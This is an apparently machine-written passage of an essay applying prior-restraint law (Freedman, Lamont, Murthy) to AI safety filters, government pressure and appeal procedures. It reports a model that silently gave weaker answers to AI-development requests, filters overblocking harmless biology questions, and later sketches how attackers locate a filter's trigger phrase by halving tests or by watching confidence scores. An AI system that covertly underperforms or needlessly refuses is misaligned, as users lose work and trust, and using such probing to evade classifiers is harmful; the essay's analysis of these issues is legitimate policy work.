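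Anthropic may have had better evidence of a hostile motive. The Pentagon had earlier labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security* explains that Anthropic challenged that decision partly on First Amendment grounds. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted for the same reason as the Pentagon. Anthropic was also unlikely to argue the point in court, since it didn't join Legion's suit and publicly thanked the administration for its help.

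### Telling the company's limits from the state's

A user might sue if the company won't, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard that is. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they could not sue. Each needed to show that a particular official's pressure on a particular platform had led to a restriction on their own posts, and that this was likely to happen again. The link was hard to prove because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often done so before officials intervened.

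Users of Fable 5 would have the same difficulty because it already had a cybersecurity filter at launch. Suppose the July version blocked 1,000 harmless coding requests a day, and the June version would have blocked 600 of them anyway. A programmer with one blocked request could show only a 40 percent chance that the July change caused the block. Someone who had saved a prompt that worked in the three days before the shutdown and failed afterwards would have better evidence, but would still need to show that officials had asked for the change. Anthropic wrote that it trained the classifier while "working closely with the government", which suggests a link but leaves unclear who wanted what.

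For the other filters there is even less to go on. The Commerce Department's testing center examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but the published accounts do not mention any demand about biology. SpeechMap points out that three different histories would look the same from outside:

| What may have happened with the biology filter | Who set the limit | Record of a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had no demands | Anthropic | None |
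| Officials would have made demands, but the existing filter already satisfied them | Anthropic, though it might not be free to loosen it | None, or internal notes |
| Officials made demands that the existing filter already met | Both | Probably some |

SpeechMap says that no public records request could tell these histories apart. That is convincing for the second, where a company obeys a demand before anyone makes it. It is less convincing for the third, because an actual demand tends to leave emails, drafts or witnesses. Outsiders can't identify the source of a limit from the model's refusals, but a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry might uncover that evidence.

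Two other claims in SpeechMap's post need correcting. SpeechMap faults the government for not using the voluntary review in June, but agencies had until August 1 to design it. SpeechMap also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully loosen the cybersecurity filter, but Anthropic did so in September by letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The company may have been freer than SpeechMap thought, or officials may have privately agreed to the change. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this supports SpeechMap's main point.

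The uncertainty is likely to grow. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. If an official finds a filter too weak during testing and Anthropic adjusts it, the public will see only the finished version, whereas the publishers in 1963 could show the Supreme Court the notices that Rhode Island had sent.

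### If the law required one filter or the other

A government could require companies to block certain requests or certain answers. Either rule would be state action and would stop an exchange before the user had read the answer. A court could therefore treat both as prior restraints, though the arguments would differ.

A request filter required by the government screens the user's own words, so a challenger could rely on the user's rights without first proving that AI output is speech. The government might reply that a prompt is an instruction to a machine, more like pressing a button than addressing an audience. That describes a prompt like "break into this server" fairly well, but not a nurse's question or a half-finished essay. The rule would also be harder to defend as narrow, since it would block questions that would have received harmless answers.

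A required output filter acts on text whose legal status is unsettled, so on Salib's view the government would face a weaker objection than it would to a request filter. It could also better defend the filter's accuracy, because an output filter could let harmless answers through. If a court asked whether the government had a less restrictive option, the availability of output filters could count against a law requiring request filters. The government would then need evidence that output filters miss too much, for example because attackers disguise dangerous answers with harmless words.

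Export law might distinguish more sharply between requests and outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer could be controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop an item that export rules already cover. But the answer doesn't exist when the user asks for it, and Commerce has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. On that reasoning, the department could try to stop finished attack code from reaching a foreign user, but it would have more trouble justifying a block on the question, which might have produced only a refusal.

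## What court procedure suggests for the design of refusals

American courts have sometimes let officials screen expression in advance if the officials followed strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could make cinemas submit films for approval, but set out procedures the state had to follow when reviewing them. An AI company that filters under its own policy has no duty to follow those procedures, but it can borrow the ones that would catch its mistakes.

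### A film the censors would have approved

Maryland made it a crime to show a film without a license from its Board of Censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state conceded that the board would have licensed the film. Freedman argued that Maryland's system made the board's mistakes too hard to correct. He did not argue that all film review was unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court had rejected that claim four years earlier.

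The board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the first ruling took four months and the appeal took six. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, noted that a cinema may have too little at stake in one film to fight a long case, while its distributor can show the film in other states. The board's decision could therefore stand just because nobody found it worthwhile to sue. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, but there were only three, and exhibitors had probably appealed the worst decisions.

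The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction and set three requirements:

1. The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any restraint before the ruling can only preserve the status quo.
3. A court must reach a final decision promptly.

Brennan pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. It provided for a hearing one day after the two sides stated their positions, and a decision within two days of the hearing. Justices Douglas and Black agreed that Freedman should win, but they would not have allowed any film censorship, however fast the procedure.

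### Applying the three requirements to filters

The burden of proof determines who has to act after a refusal. Before *Freedman*, a Maryland exhibitor had to sue; afterwards, the state did. A filter follows the *Freedman* principle if its first flag automatically starts a second check, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier, rather than leaving the user to rephrase the question, complain or apply for access.

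The burden of proof also determines how sure the censor has to be. An output filter can identify a dangerous passage in the answer, but it is harder to be sure with a request filter, which can only estimate *r*, the share of answers to that question that would be dangerous. If the company had to show that danger was more likely than not, it could block a request only when *r* was above 50 percent. That standard would be far too strict when a missed dangerous answer does much more harm than a wrongful block.

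A company can still accept a weaker burden of proof by keeping evidence, for each subject it blocks, that its model gives real help with causing harm. Companies often require less evidence to act against an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, allows the company to warn users, or to limit, suspend or end their access, if it suspects they may have broken the rules.

The second requirement suits output filters well, and OpenAI already does something similar when it pauses GPT-6 Astra's text for a separate check. A request filter can also hold a question briefly, but an approved question can still get an unsafe answer, so the answer may need its own check.

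A restraint can also outlast the question that caused it, as when a chat in Anthropic's apps stays on Opus after a switch. If developers have set up a fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so that the developers don't pay for attempts that would predictably fail.

The third requirement, that a court make the decision, is the hardest to copy. Brennan wanted a court because judges are independent of the censor and hear both sides. A second classifier is fast, but the same company trains it to apply the same policy, and it can't question the user under oath. A human reviewer can use more judgment, but still works for the company unless the company brings in an outsider.

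Anthropic invites Fable users to report blocks that seem wrong, and uses the reports to make its safeguards more precise. This may help later users, but it doesn't guarantee the person who reported the block a decision on their original question. For one category, refusals of requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, developers can take a specific case to support staff if rewording the prompt doesn't work.

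### A flagged question about measles

Suppose a biology teacher asks a chatbot why the measles vaccine has needed so little change since the 1960s, while flu vaccines need regular updates. The answer is that the parts of the measles virus that antibodies recognize have changed very little, while those of flu viruses change often. This answer wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but the request filter flags the question because it is about virology.

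| Response | What the teacher gets | What the teacher can do about the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Silent block | A deliberately weak answer, or none, with no explanation | Little, because the teacher may not know there was a block |
| Flat refusal | No answer | Look elsewhere or guess at a different wording |
| Fallback with notice | Probably a good answer from a weaker model | Check the answer or try the first model again |
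| Refusal with the rule named | No answer, but a reason such as "virology" | Report the mistake or look for another source |
| Second review by a better classifier | Probably the full answer, moments later | Nothing, if the review works |
| Second review by a person | Perhaps the full answer, but after the lesson | Wait or look elsewhere |

The fallback suits this teacher because a weaker model can explain measles well. It would be less useful to a vaccine researcher who needed the stronger model's help. The researcher would gain more from a second review or from knowing which rule to ask about. For both of them, the worst response is switching to the weaker model without telling the user. This has the same fault as an unannounced omission in a safe completion, except that here the filter has misjudged the whole question.

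These responses work better together. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 harmless virology questions, a second classifier clears 900, and a weaker model answers 95 of the other 100 well. Only five users still need a person to look at their case. (The numbers are invented.)

An output filter would probably not have flagged the teacher's answer if its rule covered only dangerous instructions. But if the rule covers all virology, an honest reviewer should uphold a block by either filter, and an appeal can fix that only if the reviewer has the power to question the rule. Douglas and Black thought that better procedure could not make film censorship acceptable. A milder version of their objection applies here, because a polite notice and a quick appeal may make users more willing to tolerate a bad rule, and so make it easier for the company to keep.

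### What companies have told users

Anthropic tried a silent restriction when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. When the system detected certain requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic.

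Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept the restriction. Its explanation was that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time, whereas it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release the model sooner with very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

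Secrecy helps against attackers, who will have trouble finding out what a filter blocks if they can't tell when it has fired. But an honest engineer can't tell either, and might spend days looking for a fault in their own code. The company also loses complaints that would help it check whether false positives really are rare. By September the limits were visible, and AI development was still among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false positive rates, so a filter could evidently be both visible and fairly precise, and secrecy had mainly saved time.

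When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's API now usually gives the developer a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. Both fields are empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named category. The developer decides whether to show any of this to the person who asked. A teacher who saw "bio" would know which subject had caused the refusal, but not which part of the question.

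Even a vague reason for a refusal can expose a mistake. In the test of storytelling tools, Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts, citing "violative cyber content", a phrase that also appears in a sample explanation from Anthropic. The phrase was little help in rewriting the prompts, but anyone could see that it didn't apply to them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* returns a policy category with each verdict and confidence score, so an application can handle each kind of risk differently. The application's operator can also count wrongful flags by category to see which part of the policy causes the most. On seven sets of test prompts, the larger version wrongly flagged an average of 3.5 percent of safe prompts.

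HaloGuard's category is less specific than a citation to a rule. The developers used 2,940 subcategories to write its training examples, but the finished classifier assigns one of 75 labels. The label is also a prediction, like the verdict. Labeling the measles question "biological weapons" would show that it resembled examples in that category, but not that the teacher had broken a rule about weapons. And because HaloGuard checks only requests, its label can't identify anything dangerous in the answer.

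### Verified access and the reply card

A company can also give selected people a less restrictive filter. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life-science professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, each with fewer blocks than the public models.

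OpenAI has comparable schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved users can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors closely for abuse. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which Liu compares to Anthropic's cybersecurity program in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

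Verification works by lowering the base rate of harmful intent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask how to alter a virus means harm, and vetting reduces that to 1 in 100,000. If the filter's error rates stay the same, there will be about 100 times as many wrongful blocks for each correct one among vetted users as among the public. The company can therefore justify a looser filter for vetted users. But an impostor, or a thief who steals a vetted account, gets the looser filter too.

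Professional researchers gain the most from the program. The teacher probably gains nothing, and neither do many students, journalists and independent scientists. OpenAI tells applicants to contact their account representative, but most ChatGPT users don't have one. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 virology questions a month, 400 of them from people at institutions that qualify. If the people who asked half of those 400 questions get access, the program fixes 200 wrongful blocks and leaves 800.

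The reply card in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which the Supreme Court decided less than three months after *Freedman*, was a much lighter requirement. People had to return the card to receive communist mail, and Corliss Lamont sued instead. Justice Douglas wrote for the Court that the government could not make people ask for their mail in this way. He thought the requirement was almost certain to deter them, especially public officials and teachers who could lose their jobs if others learned what they read.

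Applicants for verified access may have to reveal their employer, their security arrangements and an unpublished research plan, and the company can still turn them down. Afterwards the company has a record linking named people to sensitive work, which a court could order it to produce or a hacker could steal. This might concern a reporter investigating a weapons program, even if it may not concern a vaccine laboratory.

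*Lamont* still doesn't show that verified access is wrong. Lamont had a right to the mail, and anyone who returned the card could have it, much like a library patron who asked to have a page unblocked. But an AI company can't safely give detailed help with altering viruses to everyone who asks. The case is a better objection to making people identify themselves for answers that were never dangerous, such as the one about measles. It also binds only the government, but Anthropic developed its biology access program in partnership with the US government, so a rejected applicant might try to show that officials had a part in the rejection.

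*Freedman* suggests that a company could set a deadline for each application, give reasons for a rejection and let someone other than the first reviewer reconsider it. OpenAI's description of its life-science program mentions "a range of governance and safety indicators", but no deadline or appeal. This leaves OpenAI with discretion that may be necessary, but courts distrusted that kind of discretion in licensing officials.

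### How far the objections reach

Courts decide far fewer cases than filters do. A service that receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05 percent of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its newest classifier system, would refuse 50,000 a day. Reviewing each refusal for three minutes would take about 313 people working eight-hour days. If users appeal only 5 percent of refusals, about 16 reviewers would be enough, though some appeals will come from attackers, and people who don't notice a block won't appeal.

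This is a good objection to having a person review every refusal, but a poor one to an automatic second check or to telling users about a block, which takes almost no effort. The company can also have people review a random sample of refusals. Reviewing 400 at three minutes each would take 20 hours and estimate the share of wrongful blocks to within about 5 percentage points, apart from the reviewers' own mistakes. Sampling wouldn't help every affected user, but it would reveal a bad rule without waiting for complaints.

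Explanations can also help attackers, especially when they are precise. Suppose a prompt has 64 phrases and exactly one triggers the filter. An attacker who learns only whether a prompt passed can find the trigger in six tries by testing half of the remaining phrases each time. Naming the phrase in the refusal would make those tries unnecessary. Real classifiers respond to combinations of words, which usually makes the search harder and a precise explanation more valuable.

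A confidence score may be worse, because an attacker can reword the request and watch the score fall. A broad category reveals much less, since someone who asks about altering a virus already knows the subject is biology. The objection therefore supports withholding scores and trigger phrases from the public, but not hiding the block itself. A trusted reviewer can still see those details.

The most serious objection is that some harms are too grave to correct later. In *Freedman*, a mistake in the exhibitor's favor would have meant people saw an obscene film. Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. If a dangerous answer would do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the company should block even when *r* is only about 0.1 percent. It would be reckless to make the company prove that harm was likely, or to release the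 answer because a reviewer missed a deadline.

But *Freedman* allowed the state to hold a film briefly while a court decided whether it could be shown. A company can likewise keep a dangerous answer blocked while telling the user about the block, giving a broad reason and checking the decision. Grave harm justifies a lower standard of proof and a cautious default, but only for subjects where the company has evidence that its model could contribute to such harm. Anthropic had that evidence for some areas of biology when it launched Fable 5, but its filter also blocked questions about mitochondria.
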